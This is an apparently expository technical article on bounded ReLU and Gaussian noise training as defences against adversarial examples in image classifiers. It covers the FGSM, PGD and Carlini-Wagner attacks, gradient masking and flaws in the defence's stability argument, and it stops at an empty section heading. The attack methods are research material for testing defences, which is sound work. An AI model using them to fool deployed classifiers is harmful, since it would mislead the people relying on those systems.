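# Bounded ReLU and Gaussian noise training as defences against adversarial examples

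## Adversarial examples and how defences are tested

Bounded ReLU and Gaussian noise augmentation are changes to an image classifier meant to protect it against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Bounded ReLU caps the output of every neuron. Gaussian noise augmentation adds copies of the training images with random noise on them. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, combined the two into a defence that needs little extra computation. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, fooled the defended networks every time with an existing attack.

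### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel, as a number from 0 to 1, and returns one label from a fixed set. It computes the label through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a non-linear activation function to each sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answers on the training images are.

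The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an image x, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit of any other class. In this example, the margin is 1 if the first class is correct. An attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

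Nearly all the experiments use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, represented by 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Each has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. MNIST is much the easier of the two, and almost all its pixels are either black or white, so success on MNIST alone is weak evidence that a defence works. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that simply rounding each pixel to black or white already gives an MNIST classifier a good deal of robustness.

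The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the picture's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a classifier for photographs, labelled the original "panda" with a probability of 57.7% and the altered version "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that a human cannot see any difference between the two pictures.

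Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the rise is about 3.9 for an image of MNIST's size and 15.4 for one of CIFAR-10's. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.1. ReLU networks are not linear, but their designers chose ReLU because its nearly linear behaviour makes training easy. Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported some direct support for this explanation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Moving in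 a straight line from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions, they found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

### Measuring a small change

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the list of changes to the n pixel values. The two usual measures of distortion are

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

L2 is ordinary straight-line length, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. They can rank two changes differently by size. Turning one pixel of an MNIST image from black to white gives a distortion of 1 on both measures, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ distortion of only 0.1 but an L2 distortion of 2.8. Neither models human vision faithfully, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend their use by arguing that a network that fails against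 these simple, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

An L∞ distortion of 0.5 can turn any image into a flat grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess at that level. On MNIST, the median L2 distance between a digit and the nearest image with a different label is below 9, which roughly limits what any defence could achieve there. Papers also use different units. A distortion of 8 on CIFAR-10 usually means 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

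Researchers report robustness in two ways. One is accuracy at a fixed distortion: choose ε, let an attack change each test image by at most ε, and count the images that the network still labels correctly. The quantity behind it is the worst-case loss,

E [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ],

where f is the network, y the correct label and E the average over images. The other is mean distortion: for each image, find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and average the sizes of those changes,

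E [ min ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that f gets wrong ].

Accuracy at a fixed distortion and mean distortion both come from the curve of accuracy against ε. The first is the height of the curve at one point, and the second is the area under it, provided that an image the network gets wrong from the start counts as a distance of zero. A defence can therefore raise the mean distortion by a quarter and still leave accuracy at some chosen ε at zero. Reporting only one of the two measures can make a modest defence look either useful or worthless.

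Mean distortion also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. On the same MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distortion of 1.94 for the easiest wrong class for each image, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. The mean distortions that two papers report for an undefended MNIST network may well not be comparable, because the attacks may have had different goals.

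### Three attacks

Training holds the image fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which each weight should move. The three main attacks compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, holding the weights fixed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

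The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the most damaging change possible within an L∞ distortion of ε. For a deep network it is an approximation, but often a good enough one. With ε = 0.25, the method caused a network that otherwise made hardly any errors to misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images. It was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

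Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. The attacker starts at a random point within distance ε of the image and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)))

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π is a projection. For L∞ the projection just clips: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. Because the attacker computes a fresh gradient at every step, the path can follow the bends in the loss that FGSM overshoots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 40 steps of 0.01 within ε = 0.3 on MNIST. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the runs ended at many different places but at very similar values of the loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on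 gradients alone would do much better than PGD. That is a conjecture from experiments, and they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist.

FGSM and PGD fix the distortion and make the loss as large as they can. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest distortion that changes the answer. In its L2 form, the attacker picks a target class t and minimises

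‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 ).

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second, the logit loss, is the amount by which the target class still trails the leading class, and it becomes zero as soon as the target draws level, after which only the distance matters. The constant c sets the balance between them. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel then stays between 0 and 1 without any clipping.
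2. Choose a value of c and minimise the sum by gradient descent, for up to 10,000 iterations.
3. If the result is an adversarial example, try a smaller c. If it is not, try a larger one. Twenty rounds of this binary search close in on the smallest c that works.
4. Keep the successful example with the least distortion.

The search for c matters because a small c leaves the image almost unchanged, while a large one makes the descent move quickly towards the target class without doing much to limit distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but distortion increased as c grew.

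The choice of logits over probabilities matters even more for what follows. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions, and the best and worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the examples they produced. Softmax flattens out when a network is confident, which causes problems for losses built on probabilities but not for those built on logits. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so no single value of c worked at both points.

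The 2017 experiments use two older attacks, DeepFool and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). DeepFool treats the network as linear, computes the shortest step across the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. JSMA alters only a few pixels, choosing in each round those whose change most favours the target class.

### What a failed attack proves

Each of these attacks needs gradients, and therefore access to a network. A white-box attack uses the architecture and weights of the network it targets, including any defence. An attacker without that access can train a similar network, make adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. These transfer attacks work surprisingly often. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes one against a digit classifier that MetaMind had trained and hosted on its own servers. The attackers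 could see only the labels it returned. Starting from 150 images, they used those labels to train a substitute network, which reached only 81.2% accuracy. FGSM examples made on the substitute with ε = 0.3 still fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% of the time.

Defences must still withstand white-box attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues cite a principle from cryptography that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works, because that knowledge won't stay secret. A white-box attacker has everything a transfer attacker has and more, so a well-executed white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack.

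A failed white-box attack does not show that a network is robust. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the defender has to rule out all of them. Every image has a true minimum distortion that will fool the network, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states formally that the distortion an attack finds is only an upper bound on that minimum. A better attack can lower the bound.

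Defensive distillation is the standard example of a defence that appeared strong until it was tested with a better attack. It trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and it reduced the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the defence had not removed the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven appeared strong because attackers could not use their gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

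Their diagnosis is generally called gradient masking, which means that a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still lie close by. It can arise by design or by accident. Tramèr and colleagues studied a large photograph classifier trained on examples from a one-step attack similar to FGSM. When they ran that attack directly on the network, the network misclassified 26.6% of images. When they made the examples on a different, undefended network and transferred them, the figure rose to 36.3%. The weaker kind of attacker did better, which should be impossible if the white-box attack is working properly. Training had put sharp bends into the loss around each image, so the local gradient gave the attacker no useful direction.

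Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is obscuring the gradients that attacks rely on: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and attacks fall short of 100% success even with no limit on distortion. Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is sound. A better test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence after considering why existing attacks might fail on it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tests thirteen defences this way. It concludes that the techniques in a poorly tested defence may still have some merit, but that a strong adaptive evaluation is needed to support that claim.

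### Adversarial training and the wish for something cheaper

Adversarial training is the obvious remedy: make adversarial examples against the network as it learns, and train on those. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples, which cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone and stated the aim as a contest between two optimisers,

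min over θ of E [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

in which the inner search finds the worst change to each image and the outer one adjusts the weights θ to withstand it. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step white-box PGD attack with ε = 8, against 56.1% under FGSM and 87.3% on clean images. Less than half is no triumph. But Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence too and could not invalidate its claims, which is more than they could say of most of the others.

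Training against PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each batch of CIFAR-10 images, so each weight update required seven extra gradient computations, or roughly eight times the work of ordinary training. On MNIST they used forty steps. They also needed larger networks, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes returned the same class for every image.

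Zantedeschi and colleagues wanted a defence that avoided this overhead and wasn't tied to any one attack. Drawing random noise takes very little computation compared with crafting adversarial examples, and a capped activation function adds no training step. They also objected that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions around each image, usually one, and leaves it exposed in the rest. This is a fair description of training on FGSM examples, the version they used for comparison, but a less fair one of PGD training, which starts from a new random point each time it processes an image. FGSM training needs only one extra gradient per update, so their defence saves more computation when compared with PGD training, where the objection is weaker. They aimed only to force the attacker into changes so large that a person would notice them, not to make adversarial examples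 impossible.

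## Bounded ReLU: capping what each neuron can pass on

The first half of the defence changes nothing in a network except its activation function. Ordinary ReLU is max(0, x), where x is a unit's pre-activation, the sum that enters the activation function. Bounded ReLU adds a ceiling t:

fₜ(x) = 0 for x < 0

fₜ(x) = x for 0 ≤ x < t

fₜ(x) = t for x ≥ t

With t = 1, pre-activations of −2, 0.4 and 7 become 0, 0.4 and 1. ReLU would return 0, 0.4 and 7.

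Zantedeschi and colleagues advise choosing t based on the range of the inputs. If t is too small, little of the signal gets through the network and accuracy suffers, while a t that is too large makes the network behave like an ordinary ReLU network. They used t = 1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The input range is a rough guide at best, because a hidden unit receives a weighted sum of its inputs. With 784 inputs and weights of 0.05, that sum can reach 39.2. The relevant range is that of the pre-activations, which depends on the weights and can differ between layers.

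### Where the function came from

Capped ReLU units predate their use as a defence. Krizhevsky (2010), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, capped them at 6 in a network that learned features from 1.6 million unlabelled images. The cap helped the network learn sparse features, which are zero most of the time, earlier in training. Engineers still call units with this cap ReLU6. When Krizhevsky reused the features in a classifier, the range from 0 to 6 made the lower layers more likely to memorise the training images, so he lowered the cap to 1. This lost little information because few activations had ever exceeded 1. In a sample of 100 images, 79% of activations were exactly zero and 90% were below 0.1.

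Zantedeschi and colleagues took bounded ReLU from a 2016 paper on stable training by Shan Sung Liew and two co-authors. Liew's doctoral thesis, *An Efficient and Effective Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Pattern Recognition* (2016), explains the motive. Older S-shaped activation functions flatten out at both ends, which leaves the lower layers with little gradient. ReLU avoids this for positive inputs, but its outputs have no upper limit and can overflow the computer's number format. Bounded ReLU was a compromise between the two. Liew tested it on handwritten digits and faces, without an attacker. According to *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, the function later reappeared as ReLUN, apparently invented independently.

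Bounded ReLU's other uses mostly exploit its fixed range. Engineers often store activations as small integers to save memory and time. *PACT* (2018) notes that unbounded ReLU outputs need more bits, and a cap eases this problem. A higher cap preserves more of the large activations but leaves larger gaps between the values an integer can represent, as *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Clipping also helps deep networks train when most of their activations are zero, the subject of *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (2024).

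### Do errors accumulate?

Zantedeschi and colleagues had a different reason for the cap. Each layer works on the previous layer's outputs, so a small change in the pixels can build up through the network until it activates the wrong units near the top. ReLU puts no upper limit on the positive signals it passes on. They argued that a cap should curtail the build-up.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) observed the same growth in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* and called it the error amplification effect. They found that even after a filter had removed most of the adversarial noise from an image, the remainder could grow from layer to layer and still produce a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured the growth in VGG-16,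 a network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. For each neuron, they divided the change that a PGD attack caused in its output by the size of its output on the clean image. The table gives the average ratio in the last four convolutional layers, for an undefended network and for one trained on PGD examples. Distortions are in steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Layer | Undefended, ε = 1 | Undefended, ε = 8 | PGD-trained, ε = 1 | PGD-trained, ε = 8 |
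|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

In the undefended network, changing each pixel by a single step altered the signal in the last convolutional layer by about the signal's own size. Adversarial training cut this change to about a tenth of the signal's size.

So the growth is real, but it is less clear that it causes adversarial examples. Any successful attack has to end in a large change at the output, so some growth along the way is to be expected. Capping each neuron also may not be the remedy, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the amplification must come from the weights. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compares FGSM perturbations with random ones of the same size. In the third stage of the network, the random perturbations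 shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end, where they pointed closely along the direction that the stage's final unit stretched most. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) similarly reports that, across 12 combinations of dataset and network, a few transitions between layers often accounted for most of the amplification. Attacks find the directions that the weights stretch, and a cap has no effect on that stretching until a neuron reaches it.

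Adversarial examples also occur in linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers for errors to accumulate across. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked several trained on MNIST. For the most accurate, an average L2 distortion of about 1.7 was enough to misclassify every training image. Two networks with hidden layers of sigmoid units required about 1.6 and 1.8. A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, the same range as bounded ReLU with t = 1, and its slope never exceeds ¼. Despite this cap and gentler slope, the networks' adversarial examples were about as close as those of the linear classifier. Training can make up for a gentle slope with larger weights. Penalising large weights made more of a difference. The most heavily penalised linear classifier required a distortion of about 3.9, although its test error was 20%, up from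 7.4%.

Zantedeschi and colleagues also argued against a rival explanation, that attacks work by switching off units the network needs. If so, they reasoned, shortcut connections that carry a signal past several layers should make a network more robust, and capping should make it less robust. Their network with shortcuts resisted attacks no better than the one without, which they took as a sign that errors accumulate. But this result does not establish their hypothesis, because it fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which many tiny changes add up within a single weighted sum, just as well.

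### The stability argument

The mathematical case for the cap compares how far the output of each network can move. For ReLU, Zantedeschi and colleagues borrowed a bound from Szegedy and colleagues. Take one layer with weight matrix W and constants b. If its input changes by Δx, then

‖max(0, W(x + Δx) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖WΔx‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖Δx‖

The first step holds because ReLU never enlarges a difference. In the second, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. It is therefore an upper limit on the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the factors multiply, and for the whole network F

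‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖,

where M is the product of the layers' constants. M can be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits for the eight layers of AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together, they come to about 793,000. They were careful to add that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small enough one rules them out.

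For bounded ReLU, Zantedeschi and colleagues replaced this with

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖,

where **1** is a vector of ones with one entry per output. If every output lies between 0 and t, no output can change by more than t, so with m outputs the total L2 change is at most t√m. They pointed out that this bound is tighter for a small enough t and does not depend on the learned weights, and they concluded that the cap makes the network more stable.

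The second bound stays at t√m however small Δx is, even when Δx is zero and the output cannot change. A defence against adversarial examples needs a guarantee about small changes to the input, and only M‖Δx‖ gives one. That bound also applies to the capped network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the product bound for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which includes bounded ReLU because its slope never exceeds 1. With the same weights, the capped and uncapped networks therefore have the same guarantee against small changes. Their activation functions also have the same slope between 0 and t, so the cap does not reduce the typical response either.

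The new bound is also uninformative for these networks. Zantedeschi and colleagues define F with a softmax as its last layer, so its outputs are probabilities. Two such outputs can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, which happens when each gives probability 1 to a different class, as (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) do. With t = 1 and ten classes, the bound is √10, or about 3.16. Every ten-class classifier that ends in a softmax satisfies it, including one with no defence and one that gets every image wrong. It is "tighter" than M‖Δx‖ only where M‖Δx‖ exceeds 3.16, which makes M‖Δx‖ uninformative too.

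A more careful version would apply the bound to the last hidden layer, where the cap does operate. If that layer has n units, its output can move by at most t√n. Multiplying this output by the final weight matrix W produces the logits, which can therefore move by at most ‖W‖ · t√n. This limit again depends on the learned weights, and training can enlarge those weights to offset a low cap.

The largest stretching factor of softmax in L2 distance is ½, so two sets of probabilities are never more than half as far apart as the logits that produced them. Softmax therefore shrinks the accumulated change by this measure, although Zantedeschi and colleagues say it would amplify the change further. It also keeps the classes in the same order, so it can't change the predicted class.

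### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy example makes the failure concrete. Take a network with 784 inputs, as for MNIST, and 100 identical hidden units. Every incoming weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and on a certain image each unit has a pre-activation of 0.5. The margin is the sum of the hidden outputs, each multiplied by 0.2, minus 5:

margin = 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 5 = 5

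Because 0.5 lies between 0 and 1, ReLU and bounded ReLU with t = 1 give the same hidden outputs and the same margin.

Now an attacker changes every pixel by ε, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. (Assume that each pixel has room to move.) Each pre-activation falls by 784 × 0.05 × ε = 39.2ε. The margin reaches zero when the hidden outputs have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, which requires

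ε = 0.25 / 39.2 ≈ 0.0064

That is slightly less than the shift of 0.007 that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon, and any larger change makes the network answer wrongly. The result is the same for both activation functions because no unit comes near the cap at any point in the attack.

It is realistic to assume that the units start below the cap. In Krizhevsky's features, few activations exceeded 1 even before the cap was applied, so ReLU and bounded ReLU give the same output for nearly all of them. The result also holds when the attack has to push the units upwards. If the output weights are −0.2 and the constant is +15, the margin is again 15 − 10 = 5. The attacker now has to raise the hidden outputs from 0.5 to 0.75, which takes the same 0.0064 per pixel and again keeps them below the cap.

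### Large changes and saturated units

The cap does limit how far the margin falls beyond that point. In the version with negative output weights, a change of 0.1 per pixel raises each pre-activation to 4.42. Both networks then misclassify the image, but the margin falls to −73.4 with ReLU and only to −5 with the cap, which holds each unit's output at 1.

With a larger margin, the cap can protect the network completely. If the constant is raised to 25, the margin starts at 15. The ReLU network fails once the hidden outputs reach 1.25, which takes a change of about 0.019 per pixel. In the capped network the outputs cannot exceed 1, so the margin never drops below 5, however the pixels change. This works only because these 100 units together have too little influence to change the answer. A useful classifier has to change its answer when a 3 becomes an 8, so somewhere its hidden units must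 have enough range to reverse the margin. An attacker can still use all of that range by moving many units a little.

A more realistic benefit is that no single unit can dominate. In the version with a margin of 5 and negative output weights, raising one capped unit from 0.5 to 1 removes only 0.1 from the margin, so an attacker must push 50 units to the cap to remove all of it. A single unbounded ReLU unit could remove the whole margin if its output rose by 25. The cap limits extreme activations, though, while the usual attacks on images spread small changes over many pixels and units.

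Caps also help with worst-case calculations. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that search over every permitted input to a network, for instance to prove that no adversarial example exists near an image. These programs need limits on each neuron's value, and with ReLU the calculated limits typically grow exponentially with depth. Clipped ReLU is among the remedies the paper considers, because its fixed ceiling limits the largest value a neuron could ever take, which the program must allow for. This is separate from how strongly the neuron responds to a small change.

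When a unit's pre-activation is above t, the unit is saturated, meaning its output stays at t and its slope is zero. Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards through the network and multiplying by each unit's slope, so no gradient passes back through a unit whose slope is zero. ReLU already has one flat region, below zero, and the cap adds a second.

If every pre-activation in the first toy network, with positive output weights, is 3 instead of 0.5, the ReLU network has a margin of 55 and the capped network a margin of 15. As the attacker lowers the pre-activations, the ReLU network's margin falls steadily, while the capped network's margin stays the same until the change reaches about 0.051 per pixel, when the units drop below the cap. Both margins reach zero when the pre-activation is 0.25, which takes a change per pixel of 2.75 / 39.2, or about 0.070, so capping doesn't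 move the adversarial examples any further away. The capped network shows gradient masking in its simplest form, because its gradient at the original image is zero for every pixel and FGSM would leave the image unchanged.

The comparison keeps the weights fixed, but a network trained with the cap would learn different ones. The stability argument doesn't show whether those weights are more robust, so that has to be tested by experiment. The flat region above the cap also affects training, because an image that saturates a unit provides no gradient for adjusting that unit's incoming weights. *Deep Learning with Low Precision by Half-wave Gaussian Quantization* (2017) found clipping very useful for stable training but warned that the information lost above the cap can reduce accuracy. It proposes a function that keeps rising above the cap, but ever more slowly. Bounded leaky ReLU, which Liew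 introduced alongside bounded ReLU, has a small slope below 0 and above t. Both functions restore a gradient that training and attackers can use, but they no longer strictly cap the output.

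## Gaussian noise augmentation: what training on noisy copies teaches

The other half of the defence keeps the network as it is and changes the images it trains on. Ordinary training minimises the loss J on each image. Zantedeschi and colleagues minimised the average loss over random changes to the image:

min over θ of E [ average over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ ~ N(0, σ²)

Each pixel's change is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the label y stays the same. No one can compute the inner average exactly for a deep network, so they used N noisy copies of each image instead:

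min over θ of E [ (1/N) Σᵢ J(θ, x + δᵢ, y) ]

The training data included ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. σ was meant to roughly match the largest change a person would not notice, but 0.3 is well above that, since it shifts a typical pixel by about a quarter of the range from black to white.

### Why Gaussian noise?

Zantedeschi and colleagues gave two reasons for training with Gaussian noise. Random noise of any kind explores many directions around each image, which addresses their objection to adversarial training. They expected Gaussian noise in particular to make the network's confidence fade gradually with distance from a training image, because a normal distribution makes small changes more probable than large ones.

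They illustrated this with a small network and two artificial datasets of points in a plane, one with two classes in concentric circles and the other with two classes in interlocking half-moons. For each original point they added one new point, made in one of five ways: FGSM with an L2 distortion of 0.3, JSMA, uniform noise, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, or virtual adversarial training, which looks for the change that most alters the network's output. The network's confidence varied most smoothly when the added points were made with Gaussian noise, and accuracy on the original points did not suffer.

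Noisy copies of an image rarely land close to the original, whereas many noisy points in a plane do. With n pixels, the length of the noise is almost always close to σ√n. On MNIST at σ = 0.3 this is 8.4, and nearly every copy lies between 7.8 and 9.0 from its original. Training therefore rarely includes the mild changes that were meant to produce a gradual fade. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation has about the same length, so Gaussian noise loses most of its special advantage. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found that the robustness of linear classifiers grows with dimension in the same way for both kinds of noise.

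How gradually confidence fades depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose the training set has only two images, of different classes, a distance D apart. The classifier that minimises the noise objective compares how likely each image, with noise added, was to produce a given point. At either image, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of its own class is D²/(2σ²). For points in a plane half a unit apart, with σ = 0.3, that is about 1.4, or a confidence of 80%. For two digits 9 apart it is 450, a confidence that a computer would round to 100%. On the line from one digit to the other, confidence stays above 95% until about 0.03 before the midpoint. So the objective favours a sensible boundary, halfway between the digits, but confidence falls sharply there.

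### Are ten copies enough?

Zantedeschi and colleagues also gave a bound on the error from using N copies. If μ is the true average loss, then

Pr[ |sample average − μ| ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−t²N / 2σ²)

They attributed this to Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to bounded quantities, but the usual classification loss has no upper limit. A similar inequality holds for Gaussian noise, with a factor of 2 in front and L²σ² in place of σ², where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the image. Their exponent is therefore right only if the loss changes no faster than the input. With L = 1 and σ = 0.3, the average loss over ten copies is off by 0.3 or more at most 1.4% of the time. With L = 10, the bound exceeds 1 and so is uninformative. Networks that need defending are likely to have a large L, so the bound is probably of little use for them. The inequality also assumes that the weights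 do not depend on the noise, but training fits them to those same noisy copies.

Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, also raised the practical worry that images with more pixels need more copies to represent the noise. They avoided sampling by approximating the network's average output under noise and penalising the loss on that approximation. In most of their experiments, this made networks more robust to noise than adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of the dataset did.

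### What the average penalises

For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives the effect of the objective directly. Write ∇J for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and H for the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇J + ½ Σᵢⱼ δᵢδⱼHᵢⱼ

Now average over the noise. The gradient term disappears because each δᵢ has mean zero. The noise on different pixels is independent, so only the terms with i = j survive, and each δᵢ² has mean σ²:

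average of J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ

*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) calls the extra term a curvature penalty. This penalty is awkward because curvature can be negative, so a network could apparently lower its loss without limit by making its curvature more negative.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, had already resolved this difficulty. For an output y and a target t with squared error ½(y − t)², the second derivative has two parts. One is the squared slope (∂y/∂xᵢ)², and the other is (y − t) times the curvature of y. At the best fit, y equals the average target for that input, apart from a correction of order σ², so the second part averages out. What remains is

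(σ²/2) Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, an older method that favours smooth functions by penalising their derivatives. So noise training flattens the network's response around its training images, as Zantedeschi and colleagues hoped.

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct class. Bishop found a similar penalty for that loss, with each squared slope divided by y(1 − y). With two classes it is easier to read in terms of the margin m. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so the margin has no curvature within a piece, and the penalty becomes

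(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖²,

where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. A network can reduce the penalty by making its margin less sensitive to the pixels, but it can also do so just by becoming more confident.

All of this assumes small noise. At σ = 0.3 on MNIST, a noisy copy is about as far from its original as the nearest digit with a different label, so the expansion is only a rough guide there. Clipping noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 complicates the expansion further, because a black pixel can then only get brighter and the noise no longer averages to zero.

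To first order, adversarial training penalises only the gradient term, which averages to zero under random noise. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to this order, the worst change within an L2 distortion of ε raises the loss by ε times the length of ∇J. For an L∞ distortion of ε, the increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the components of ∇J.

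A single linear unit shows how much less Gaussian noise can affect a classifier than an adversarial perturbation of similar size. The unit has 784 weights of size 0.05, and its output is the margin between two classes. For an image that it classifies correctly with 99% confidence, the margin is about 4.6 and the loss about 0.010. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves the margin by 0.14, up about as often as down, and raises the average loss by only 0.0001. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction reduces the margin by 3.92 and raises the loss to 0.41. At 0.12 per pixel, the unit misclassifies the image. Because noise raises the loss so little, training on noisy copies would leave this unit almost unchanged.

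### Missing the harmful direction

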